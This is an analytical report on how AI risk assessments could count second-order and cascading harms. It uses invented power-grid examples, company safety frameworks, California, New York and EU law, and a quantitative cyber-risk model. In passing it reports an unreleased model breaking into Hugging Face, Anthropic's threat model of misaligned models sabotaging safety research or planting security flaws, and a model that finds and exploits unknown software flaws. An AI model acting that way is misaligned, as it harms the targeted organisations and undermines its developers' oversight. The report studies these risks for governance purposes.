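# Estimating second-order and cascading harms in AI risk assessments

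## Direct, second-order and cascading harm

When one system fails, the systems that rely on it are often harmed too, and the damage far from the first failure can exceed the damage where it began. This spread is called second-order harm or cascading failure. AI companies mostly judge how dangerous a model is by how much it would help an attacker, or by what it can do on its own. Those measurements concern the start of a disaster. Infrastructure engineers, disaster economists and insurers have long studied what follows, and an AI risk assessment can borrow much of their vocabulary.

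In a hypothetical case, an attacker uses an AI model to break into a regional power company's control system and wrecks the transformers at three substations. The damage to the company and to anyone hurt on its premises is direct harm, meaning damage to the system that fails first and to those inside it. A nearby cannery loses power and shuts down for four days. Its loss is second-order harm because it follows from the direct harm and falls on others. The term also covers later effects, such as a supermarket running short of tinned food.

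Meanwhile, the current that used to flow through the three substations shifts to the remaining lines. Two of those lines overheat and switch off, which stops a water company's pumps, and a hospital loses water pressure. This is a cascading failure, a sequence in which each failure causes or hastens the next, in the same system or in another.

Now suppose that the local gas company runs the same remote-access software, and the attacker enters both companies on one night through the same flaw. This is a common-cause failure, because the shared flaw leads to both stoppages and neither stoppage causes the other. It looks like a cascade to a resident who loses gas and power together, but its probability is calculated differently. If each company has a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 1 in 10,000.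 That chance rises to 1 in 100 if every breach comes through the shared flaw and hits both.

### How systems depend on one another

A dependency runs one way, as when a cannery needs the power company but the power company could manage without the cannery. In an interdependency, each system needs the other to work. The usual way of sorting these links, into four classes, comes from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). It remains the most widely used in American homeland security, according to Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*. The original examples are still good, and Penn State World Campus reprints them for a course on health care infrastructure.

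In a physical interdependency, systems depend on each other's goods. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver its coal, and the railway needs the station's electricity. In a cyber interdependency, a system depends on information sent over a network, as when operators run a power grid or track railcars by computer. In a geographic interdependency, systems are close enough together that one event can affect them all. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same road bridge, an explosion on the bridge can cut both, along with the road. Logical interdependency covers all other links, which in practice are links through human decisions, as when cheap petrol leads more holidaymakers to drive and the highways become congested.

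Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that that last class has become a catch-all for "human factors" and that analysts rarely include it in assessments. Yet much of the second-order harm from a cyberattack could spread this way, for example if drivers empty the filling stations out of fear, or if a company shuts down machines that still work because it no longer trusts them.

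Rinaldi and colleagues also use "interdependency" for more than mutual dependence. They point out that the power line under the bridge has no influence on the cable beside it, so their geographic class describes exposure to a common cause. Their cyber definition requires only that a system rely on an information network, even if the network doesn't rely on the system. A study that counts "interdependencies" may therefore be mixing mutual dependence, one-way dependence and physical closeness. Software that two companies share is hard to classify for the same reason, because it looks like a cyber link but, like the bridge, exposes both companies to a common cause of failure.

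### Three ways for failures to combine

Definitions of a cascade vary by field, as those collected in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect* show. For Rinaldi and colleagues, a disruption in one infrastructure must disrupt a second by causing one of its components to fail. The North American grid regulator defines a cascade as the uncontrolled loss of one grid element after another, even if the failure stays within the grid. The broad sense given above covers both.

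In Rome in 2004, a pipe that fed the cooling plant of a large telecommunications node broke and started a cascade of failures, which Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) describe in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Engineers then had to shut the cooling plant for repairs, and equipment overheated. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in, ticketing and baggage services, banks and post offices had delays, and the city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. If the distributor had then failed too, the failures could have spread back to telecommunications.

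In an escalating failure, by contrast, two things have already gone wrong independently and one makes the other worse. In the invented case, this would happen if the water company was already mending a burst main when the power went out. The blackout did not burst the pipe, but it stops the crew from pumping out the trench, so a one-day repair takes three days. An estimate that assumes every other system is working properly will miss this. The third type in Rinaldi and colleagues' scheme is the common-cause failure, such as the explosion on the bridge.

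Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics compiled from media reports, which suggest that cascades between infrastructures happen more often than people expected but seldom reach systems four or five steps away. Most reported cascades began in energy or in information and communications technology, and hit several sectors directly. Rome fits this pattern, with many victims one step from the flooded node. Long cascades would also be rare if each link had an even chance of passing a failure on, because a system five steps down the chain would then fail only about 3 times in 100. But press reports are a poor source on distant effects, since a journalist will notice a closed airport but may never hear of the factory that ran out of a part three weeks later.

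### Damaged assets and lost output

Economic losses include damaged assets and lost output. A wrecked transformer is a damaged asset with a replacement cost. The electricity that the company cannot sell and the tins that the cannery does not fill are lost output, which accumulates until somebody restores the supply. Hallegatte and Przyluski (2010), in *The Economics of Natural Disasters*, observe that writers often use "indirect losses" as a stand-in for lost output, while they classify business interruption sometimes as a direct loss, sometimes as an indirect loss and sometimes as a separate category.

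It is easier to keep apart what people lost and who lost it. With invented figures for the power company:

| | Inside the power company | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged assets | $12 million (transformers) | $3 million (food spoiled in cold stores) |
| Lost output or income | $8 million (unsold electricity) | $47 million (idle factories, closed shops) |

The direct loss is $20 million and the total loss is $70 million. Indirect loss, meaning output or income lost outside the system first hit, is $47 million. The cascade multiplier is total loss divided by direct loss, which is 3.5 here; a multiplier of 1 would mean that no harm had spread. An analyst who counted only the transformers as direct loss would get 5.8 for the same event, so published multipliers are comparable only if they use the same definition of direct loss. Output losses also have to be measured as value added. Otherwise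 the cannery's lost sales include the price of electricity it never bought, which is already counted in the power company's losses.

Two more terms apply to the output row. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a system fails to deliver, from 0 when it works fully to 1 when it has stopped. A cannery running at 70 percent of normal output has an inoperability of 0.3. Recapture means making up lost production later, for example through overtime, which reduces the final loss.

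Adding lost assets to lost output can count the same loss twice. As Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb (2016) point out in *Are Losses from Natural Disasters More Than Just Asset Losses?*, an asset is by definition worth the present value of what it will produce. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a machine that earns $10 a year forever is worth $100. If a flood destroys it and nobody replaces it, the lost output is also worth $100 today, so counting both the machine and its output would double the true loss. If the owner buys a new machine after a year, the loss is one year's output plus the price of the machine, which is ($10 + $100) ÷ 1.1 = $100 today. Adding the two is therefore correct as long as lost output is counted only until the asset is repaired or replaced.

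Real disasters are more complicated than the machine example, and Hallegatte and Vogt-Schilb use roads to explain why. Planners build the most useful roads first, so only the last and least useful one earns no more than it cost. A disaster hits useful and useless roads alike, and a surviving back road can't be moved to replace a destroyed highway. Lost output therefore depends on the average productivity of capital, which can give estimates up to three times those based on the productivity of the last unit. Losses also depend heavily on how long rebuilding takes. In their model, the loss of consumption exceeds the asset loss by 10 percent if rebuilding takes one year. If it takes ten, the excess is 80 percent according to the paper's abstract and 50 percent according to its introduction.

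Asset damage understates the harm from cyberattacks even more than it does for floods. An attacker who locks a company's computers may damage almost no property, so an assessor who looks only at the asset row could estimate the harm as close to zero.

Deaths need to be counted separately. PreventionWeb's *Direct and indirect losses* classifies people killed in a disaster as direct losses. That suits an earthquake better than a blackout, in which someone who depends on a ventilator at home may die far from the wrecked substation. Researchers can instead estimate excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected for the same place and season without the event.

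### Probability and the exceedance curve

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected loss. This figure is useful, but it doesn't show how large the loss could be. A 10 percent yearly chance of losing $10 million and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million a year, though a company might easily absorb the first loss and go bankrupt from the second.

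Insurers therefore use an exceedance curve, a graph of the yearly probability of losing at least a given amount. The following three-point example again uses invented figures. It assumes that larger first failures spread further, with cascade multipliers of 1, 2 and 5.

| Yearly probability | Direct loss of at least | Total loss of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $100 million | $200 million |
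| 0.2% | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Since 10 percent of years bring a direct loss of $10 million or more and 2 percent bring $100 million or more, 8 percent of years fall between the two. Another 1.8 percent fall between $100 million and $1 billion, and 0.2 percent are above that. Counting every loss at the bottom of its band gives a floor for the expected yearly direct loss of 0.08 × 10 + 0.018 × 100 + 0.002 × 1,000 = $4.6 million. The same calculation for total losses gives $14.4 million, about 70 percent of which comes from the 0.2 percent of years with the largest losses. If cascades grow with the size of the first failure, leaving them out lowers the estimate most for the rare, very large losses that matter most when assessing catastrophic risk.

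### Uplift and its baseline

These harms are linked to AI through uplift, which is the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm that is due to an AI model, measured against a stated baseline without that model. Suppose that 2 in 100 attempts by a certain kind of criminal succeed with ordinary tools and 6 in 100 succeed with a new model. The uplift is 4 percentage points, which triples the success rate. If these criminals already have an older, free model with which 5 in 100 attempts succeed, the new model adds only 1 percentage point. Both figures are correct. The first measures what AI as a whole contributes, and the second measures what this release adds. An uplift figure is close to meaningless without its baseline. The choice of baseline matters in practice because a company may use such results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at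 which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

Disaster economists also have to choose a baseline. Hallegatte and Przyluski define the cost of a disaster as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and they warn that several baselines are often possible. An AI risk estimate needs two such comparisons, one of the attacker with and without the model and one of the economy with and without the attack.

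### Second-order effects, externalities and nonlinear effects

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes between second-order, external and nonlinear harms. A second-order harm arises from an earlier effect; Chin's example is political instability that follows mass unemployment from automation. An external harm falls on a third party outside the activity, and it can be direct, as with carbon emissions from data centres. Nonlinearity describes the path from cause to harm, which may involve feedback or a sudden collapse out of proportion to the trigger.

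The power company example can also illustrate the missing combinations. If the company's grid withstands the loss of one line and then a second, but collapses when it loses a third, the effect is nonlinear but still confined to the company. If the cannery loses the same amount of money for each hour without electricity, its loss is second-order but linear.

Chin classes cyber offence as linear, first-order and "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of what a cyberattack could lead to, which includes disrupted supply chains and international conflict. Chin admits that the dimensions are subjective and attaches no probabilities or severities to them, so the label may not deserve much weight. Chin also treats second-order risks as unintended, but an attacker may well hit the power company in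 order to stop the cannery, and the cannery's loss is second-order whether or not the attacker intended it.

### From a capability to a total loss

An estimate that runs the whole distance has to connect a model's capability to a first failure, the first failure to its spread, and the spread to a total loss. In the simplest version, let p₀ be the yearly probability of a successful attack without the model, p₁ the probability with it, D the average direct loss and M the cascade multiplier:

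added yearly loss = (p₁ − p₀) × D × M

If the model raises the probability from 2 to 3 percent, and D and M have the power company's values of $20 million and 3.5, the added loss is $700,000 a year. An assessor who counted only direct harm would report $200,000.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. First, a capable model might also change D and M, by helping an attacker choose the substation on which most others depend. Second, multiplying averages is reliable only if the multiplier does not depend on the size of the first failure. If large failures spread further than small ones, as in the exceedance table, the product is too low.

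## What company safety frameworks and laws count as harm

AI companies publish thresholds for only the first part of that estimate, a model's effect on the probability of a successful attack. For the size of the first failure and its spread, most have only a general definition of "severe" or "catastrophic" harm. Legislators instead set thresholds for the harm itself, in deaths and dollars. The main texts contain no rule for counting a loss that passes from one victim to the next, so an assessor has to work out from the definitions whether such a loss counts.

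### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer one.

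The newer framework sorts cyber capability into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not know about, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Tier 3 if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

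A model moves up the tiers by needing less help and beating better defences, and the number of people who depend on the target hardly matters. A model that could break into a power company might land in the same tier as one that could break into an equally well-defended cinema chain, though the effects of a blackout would spread much further than those of cancelled screenings. Tier 3 mentions "critical systems", which gives the target's importance some weight. Tier 1's examples include campaigns that affect several organisations, and Tier 2's include operations that "scale damage", but more victims of the attack itself means more direct harm, and the tiers leave out second-order harm.

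The framework's definition of systemic risk includes consequences. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of "property damages or losses arising from a single incident". OpenAI also states that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm and considers both when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Its account of that process includes no worked estimate and no method for estimating losses to third parties, so an outsider can't tell whether the total would include the cannery's four idle days.

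The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. "Economic damage" would ordinarily include lost output. With the invented power company's cascade multiplier of 3.5, a direct loss of about $57 billion would bring the total loss to $200 billion, whereas the first failure would have to cause the full $200 billion if only direct losses counted.

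OpenAI tracks a capability under this framework only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" sets a baseline for uplift, requiring that nobody could bring about the same outcome with tools like those available in 2021. The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible remedy could prevent it. That fits a nerve-gas attack better than a slow cascade. If a hospital runs out of a drug three weeks after a cyberattack on its supplier, the harm was not immediate, and a single delivery from elsewhere might have prevented it. Because the criterion only governs which capabilities OpenAI tracks, and cybersecurity is already one of them, it does not stop the company from including slow harms in a cyber estimate. It could, however, keep out a future category whose harms were mostly slow.

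The older framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, whose wording closely matches Tiers 2 and 3. For High, OpenAI warns that a greater volume of existing kinds of attack could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. For Critical, it warns of catastrophe if somebody hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. In neither case does OpenAI trace how the damage would spread beyond the hacked system.

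### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold to a real model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

All the evidence concerned Astra's ability to attack software. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and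 it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

Many organisations use the same browsers and operating systems, so a single flaw could cause failures at all of them. The finding is therefore relevant to how many systems might fail together, but the announcement contains no estimate of that number or of the resulting loss. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals lower the chance that an attack succeeds but do not affect how far the damage would spread if one did.

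Between the two announcements, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra and to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and containment, both during training and after release. OpenAI did not mention a new definition of severe harm, and two weeks later it was still using the 2025 thresholds to assess Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework in preparation, for "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI could include an argument about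 spreading harm in a safety case.

### Anthropic's categories

A reader who looks for cyberattacks in the capability table of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) will not find them. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four rows:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons;
- help for well-resourced teams in making new ones;
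- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automated research and development, especially of AI itself.

Yet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk is the widest of any company's discussed here. It covers the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense, with no threshold for deaths or dollar losses. A cyberattack that spread through payment systems, ports and food supply in several countries could well fit this definition, but the table has no row for a criminal who uses a model to cause one. Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents and points to its usage policy for risks outside the scaling policy.

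Cyber harm does enter indirectly, through the row on misaligned systems. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes inserting security flaws into an organisation's code and exploiting them as one way a model could commit sabotage. The August edition covers three threat models, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In that edition, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It thus treated those incidents as evidence about how models behave. Harm from similar incidents to people who depend on the victims has no category of its own.

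Sabotage can lead to second-order harm. If a model tampers with safety research at an AI company, the direct harm might be a few misleading graphs. Nearly all of the harm that worries Anthropic would come later, when somebody relied on them. The February report gives a rough way to estimate this harm. If sabotage makes a global catastrophe 50 percent more likely in relative terms, its expected harm is about half that of the catastrophe. For example, if sabotage raised the chance from 2 percent to 3, the extra percentage point would carry half the expected harm of the original two. The estimate for the power company subtracts probabilities in the same way. Anthropic can evidently trace harm beyond the first failure when it passes through AI development, but it has published no equivalent for harm that passes through a power grid.

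Anthropic's standard of harm for new biological and chemical weapons is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The pandemic led to closed factories and postponed surgeries as well as deaths from the virus, so this standard may already include a good deal of second-order harm. Anthropic doesn't specify which consequences to compare. It defines the baseline for uplift more exactly, as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

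Anthropic (2026) has said that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the February edition gives its ratings in words. It rates sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and new weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic does separate the risk its own models add from the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, and it discusses likelihood and magnitude for individual threats. But a change from "very low" to "low" would not show whether expected harm had doubled or grown tenfold.

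### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a risk estimate. A model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A complete estimate of that harm would have to include the losses of the cannery and the hospital. But the company sets no dollar figure for "severe" and no rule for how indirect a loss can be and still count.

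Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework starts with outcomes and works back to the capabilities that could produce them. One of its cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. That outcome covers direct losses to many people, so a fraud that emptied a million bank accounts would qualify even if no one counted the sales that shops lost when the victims stopped spending.

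### The statutory lines in California and New York

The $1 billion line in OpenAI's newer framework comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Under this act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

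- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's paraphrase differs from the statute in ways that affect which harms count. It leaves out serious injuries, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the statute's threshold but not OpenAI's. It also changes "damage to, or loss of, property" to "property damages or losses", which a reader could read as including financial losses of any kind.

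The condition about human oversight matters even more for cyberattacks. In the power company example, a person uses a model to break in. If that person directs the attack throughout, California's definition excludes it, even if the blackout kills hundreds. The definition probably covers an attack that the model carries out by itself after a single instruction, although the statute does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful". OpenAI's tiers cover both autonomous attacks and help to human attackers.

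New York's RAISE Act, as originally passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act largely follows California's definition, including its lower casualty threshold and its reference to a single incident. It drops the reference to money, which might have covered some financial losses.

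### Lost sales and a week of outages

Suppose that the attack on the power company was twenty times larger, with every loss in the same proportion as before, and that the model acted alone. The total loss is now $1.4 billion. Whether the attack crosses the $1 billion line depends on which losses count:

| Losses counted | Amount | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property, inside and outside the power company | $300 million | No |
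| The same, plus the power company's lost income | $460 million | No |
| The same, plus everyone else's lost income | $1.4 billion | Yes |

SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible, which probably covers wiped or encrypted data as well as burnt-out transformers. The cannery's lost sales are harder to count as property, because the cannery never owned them. California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). It held that local businesses could not recover, in negligence, income lost because of a huge gas leak when the leak had not injured anyone or damaged their property. That case was about who may sue, so a court could still read SB 53 more broadly.

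The act's definition of property damage seems more likely to exclude lost sales than to include them. On that narrow reading, an attack with a total loss of $1.4 billion counts as $300 million. The act expressly excludes a fall in the value of equity, and a lawyer might argue that this exclusion would be pointless if financial losses never counted. But a share is itself intangible property, so the exclusion makes sense even if the definition doesn't cover lost sales.

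Deaths qualify more easily because the statute does not require victims to be near the first failure. A patient who dies at home when a ventilator stops could count towards the 50 if someone can trace the death to the attack.

The linked outages probably count as one incident, even if they last a week. The statute ties the incident to what the model does, which here is one break-in, and the harm only has to arise from it, as it did when the water company's pumps stopped. A developer might argue that the water company should have had working generators, and that its failure on the fourth day was a separate incident. But the model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so a second cause would not automatically break the chain of causation.

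The wording is harder to apply to many separate attacks. If criminals use a model to break into 100 companies over a year and each company loses $20 million of property, the total is $2 billion. But each break-in could count as a separate incident, far below the $1 billion threshold. If all 100 break-ins happened on one night through the same flaw, a court might count them as one incident or as 100. The wording therefore covers a cascade from one large failure more clearly than the automated, high-volume crime that OpenAI describes in Tier 2.

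### Systemic risk in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for systemic risk.

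This definition only partly covers cascading harm, because elsewhere in the act "value chain" means the chain from an AI model to the products that companies build on it. A faulty model inside 500 products would spread harm along that chain, as a common cause of failure in all of them. A blackout that spreads from substations to a cannery does not follow that chain. The act's preamble comes closer to describing such a cascade. It warns that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community, but a preamble only guides interpretation and does not create duties.

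The act's definition of a serious incident is more helpful, because it includes harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. Such harm can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A patient's death after the hospital lost water pressure could therefore qualify. The week-long outage might not count as an irreversible disruption, since engineers restored the power. The cannery's lost sales raise the same question as in California, because the act mentions harm to property but not lost income.

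The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, including speed, difficulty of reversal, and a tendency to compound or cascade. Companies that sign the code are to consider these characteristics when they look for systemic risks beyond the four that the code always includes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Because cyber offence is always included, a company never has to show that a cyberattack could cascade for it to count as a systemic risk. The code also has no separate step that requires companies to calculate how far a cyberattack would cascade.

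The code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. A company could rate a major cyberattack "unlikely" with a "high" impact and meet the format requirement. It would have to decide whose losses to add up only if it chose a range in euros. The code also requires companies to define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and allows them to add risk estimates or other measures. OpenAI follows this approach closely, and its description of cyber offence is nearly identical to the code's.

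### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

Regulating a model by its capabilities makes sense because a developer can test them before release, on its own computers, and repeat the test on the next model. The developer knows much less about which substations a water company relies on or how long a cannery can run on its generators. If it had to estimate such things before each release, the result might depend more on guesses about the grid than on what it had learned about the model. OpenAI includes "measurable" among its five criteria for this kind of reason.

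A capability threshold can also trigger action while the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, when it could not yet rule out Critical capability. A rule based on a loss estimate might have led to weeks of argument over the estimate.

Leaving out the cascade multiplier does not always distort a comparison between models. If an attack on a given company would spread the same way whichever of two models the attacker used, the multiplier is the same for both. The model that raises the probability of success more then also raises the expected loss more, so a developer can rank the two without knowing how the attack would spread through the grid.

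A ranking doesn't show how much risk is too much, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold would state that limit directly, for example as the largest acceptable increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues consider such thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, using that to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on capability tests for actual decisions.

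Even the ranking fails if a model changes the multiplier. Suppose two models each add 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a successful attack with a direct loss of $20 million. The first helps attackers break into whichever company has the weakest defences, and these attacks have a multiplier of 1.5. The second is also good at working out which substation the most customers depend on, and its attacks have a multiplier of 3.5. The models add expected losses of $300,000 and $700,000 a year, respectively. If both can defeat the same defences with the same amount of human help, OpenAI's cyber tiers would not distinguish between them.

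Anthropic has partly moved from fixed thresholds to arguments about risk. Its policy still has a table of capabilities, but it no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level, and it requires risk reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The company concedes the drawback that developers may disagree about what a good assessment looks like. Unlike a capability score, an argument about risk can include cascading harms, but nobody may notice if it omits them, especially if the conclusion is a word such as "low".

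A company that followed the advice of Koessler and colleagues would at least have to choose which losses to count, because it can't otherwise turn a limit on losses into a limit on capability. Suppose a company tolerates an added expected loss of $500,000 a year from attacks like the one on the invented power company. If it counts only the direct loss of $20 million, it can accept a model that raises the yearly probability of a successful attack by 2.5 percentage points. If it counts the full $70 million, the limit falls to about 0.7 percentage points.

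## How current AI risk models get from a capability to a loss

To turn a limit on losses into a limit on capability, a company needs a model that connects test scores to expected harm. Nuclear engineers have calculated the odds of reactor accidents since the 1970s. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is still no consensus on best practice.

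The most fully worked attempt discussed here concerns cyberattacks and comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. They calculate the expected yearly loss by multiplying four factors:

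number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The first three factors give the expected number of successful attacks in a year. The fourth equals the direct loss times the cascade multiplier, but only if "damage" includes losses to people outside the attacked organisation.

### A baseline without AI

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The SaferAI team's categories allow about 560 combinations, from which it kept nine that seemed realistic, had mostly happened before and were likely to become easier with AI. The nine range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs, and two involve sabotaging electricity companies.

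The team published its full baseline calculation for one scenario. A gang of about ten criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The baseline describes a world in which AI gives such gangs negligible help:

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
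|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

To estimate the probability of success, the team split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The gang gets in 60 percent of the time. Once in, it manages to run its own code 50 percent of the time, and it then gains administrator rights 70 percent of the time. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the team could multiply the probabilities of all nine uncertain steps, which gives 6.4 percent. Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year would succeed 128 times a year. At about $0.8 million per success, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

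Some of these inputs are weakly supported. The team based one of its estimates for attempts per gang on records of successful attacks, which suggest three or four successes per criminal per year. The team assumed that 10 percent of attempts succeed, which gave 350 attempts per gang. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, the result would be about 550, above the team's upper bound. The team settled on 200, mainly because of how much work ten people can do.

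Experts reviewed every baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three false probabilities.

### From test scores to expert estimates

The team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure what an AI model adds. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. No data connect scores on either benchmark to the success of real attacks, so the team asked experts to estimate the link. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to break in with an AI model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

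The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. A set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters and estimated everything again.

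Human experts did this only for the small-business scenario because the process can take a month of part-time work. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

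### What the simulations found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. The hypothetical model is probably the better guide now, given what OpenAI reported in 2026 about Astra's hacking ability. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

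The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected loss fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, but they also point to a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution whose mean is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

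Suppose that damage is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $8 million, which gives a mean of about $2.1 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls by about half, to $1 million. The simulated experts often narrowed their ranges this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI would make those attacks less damaging.

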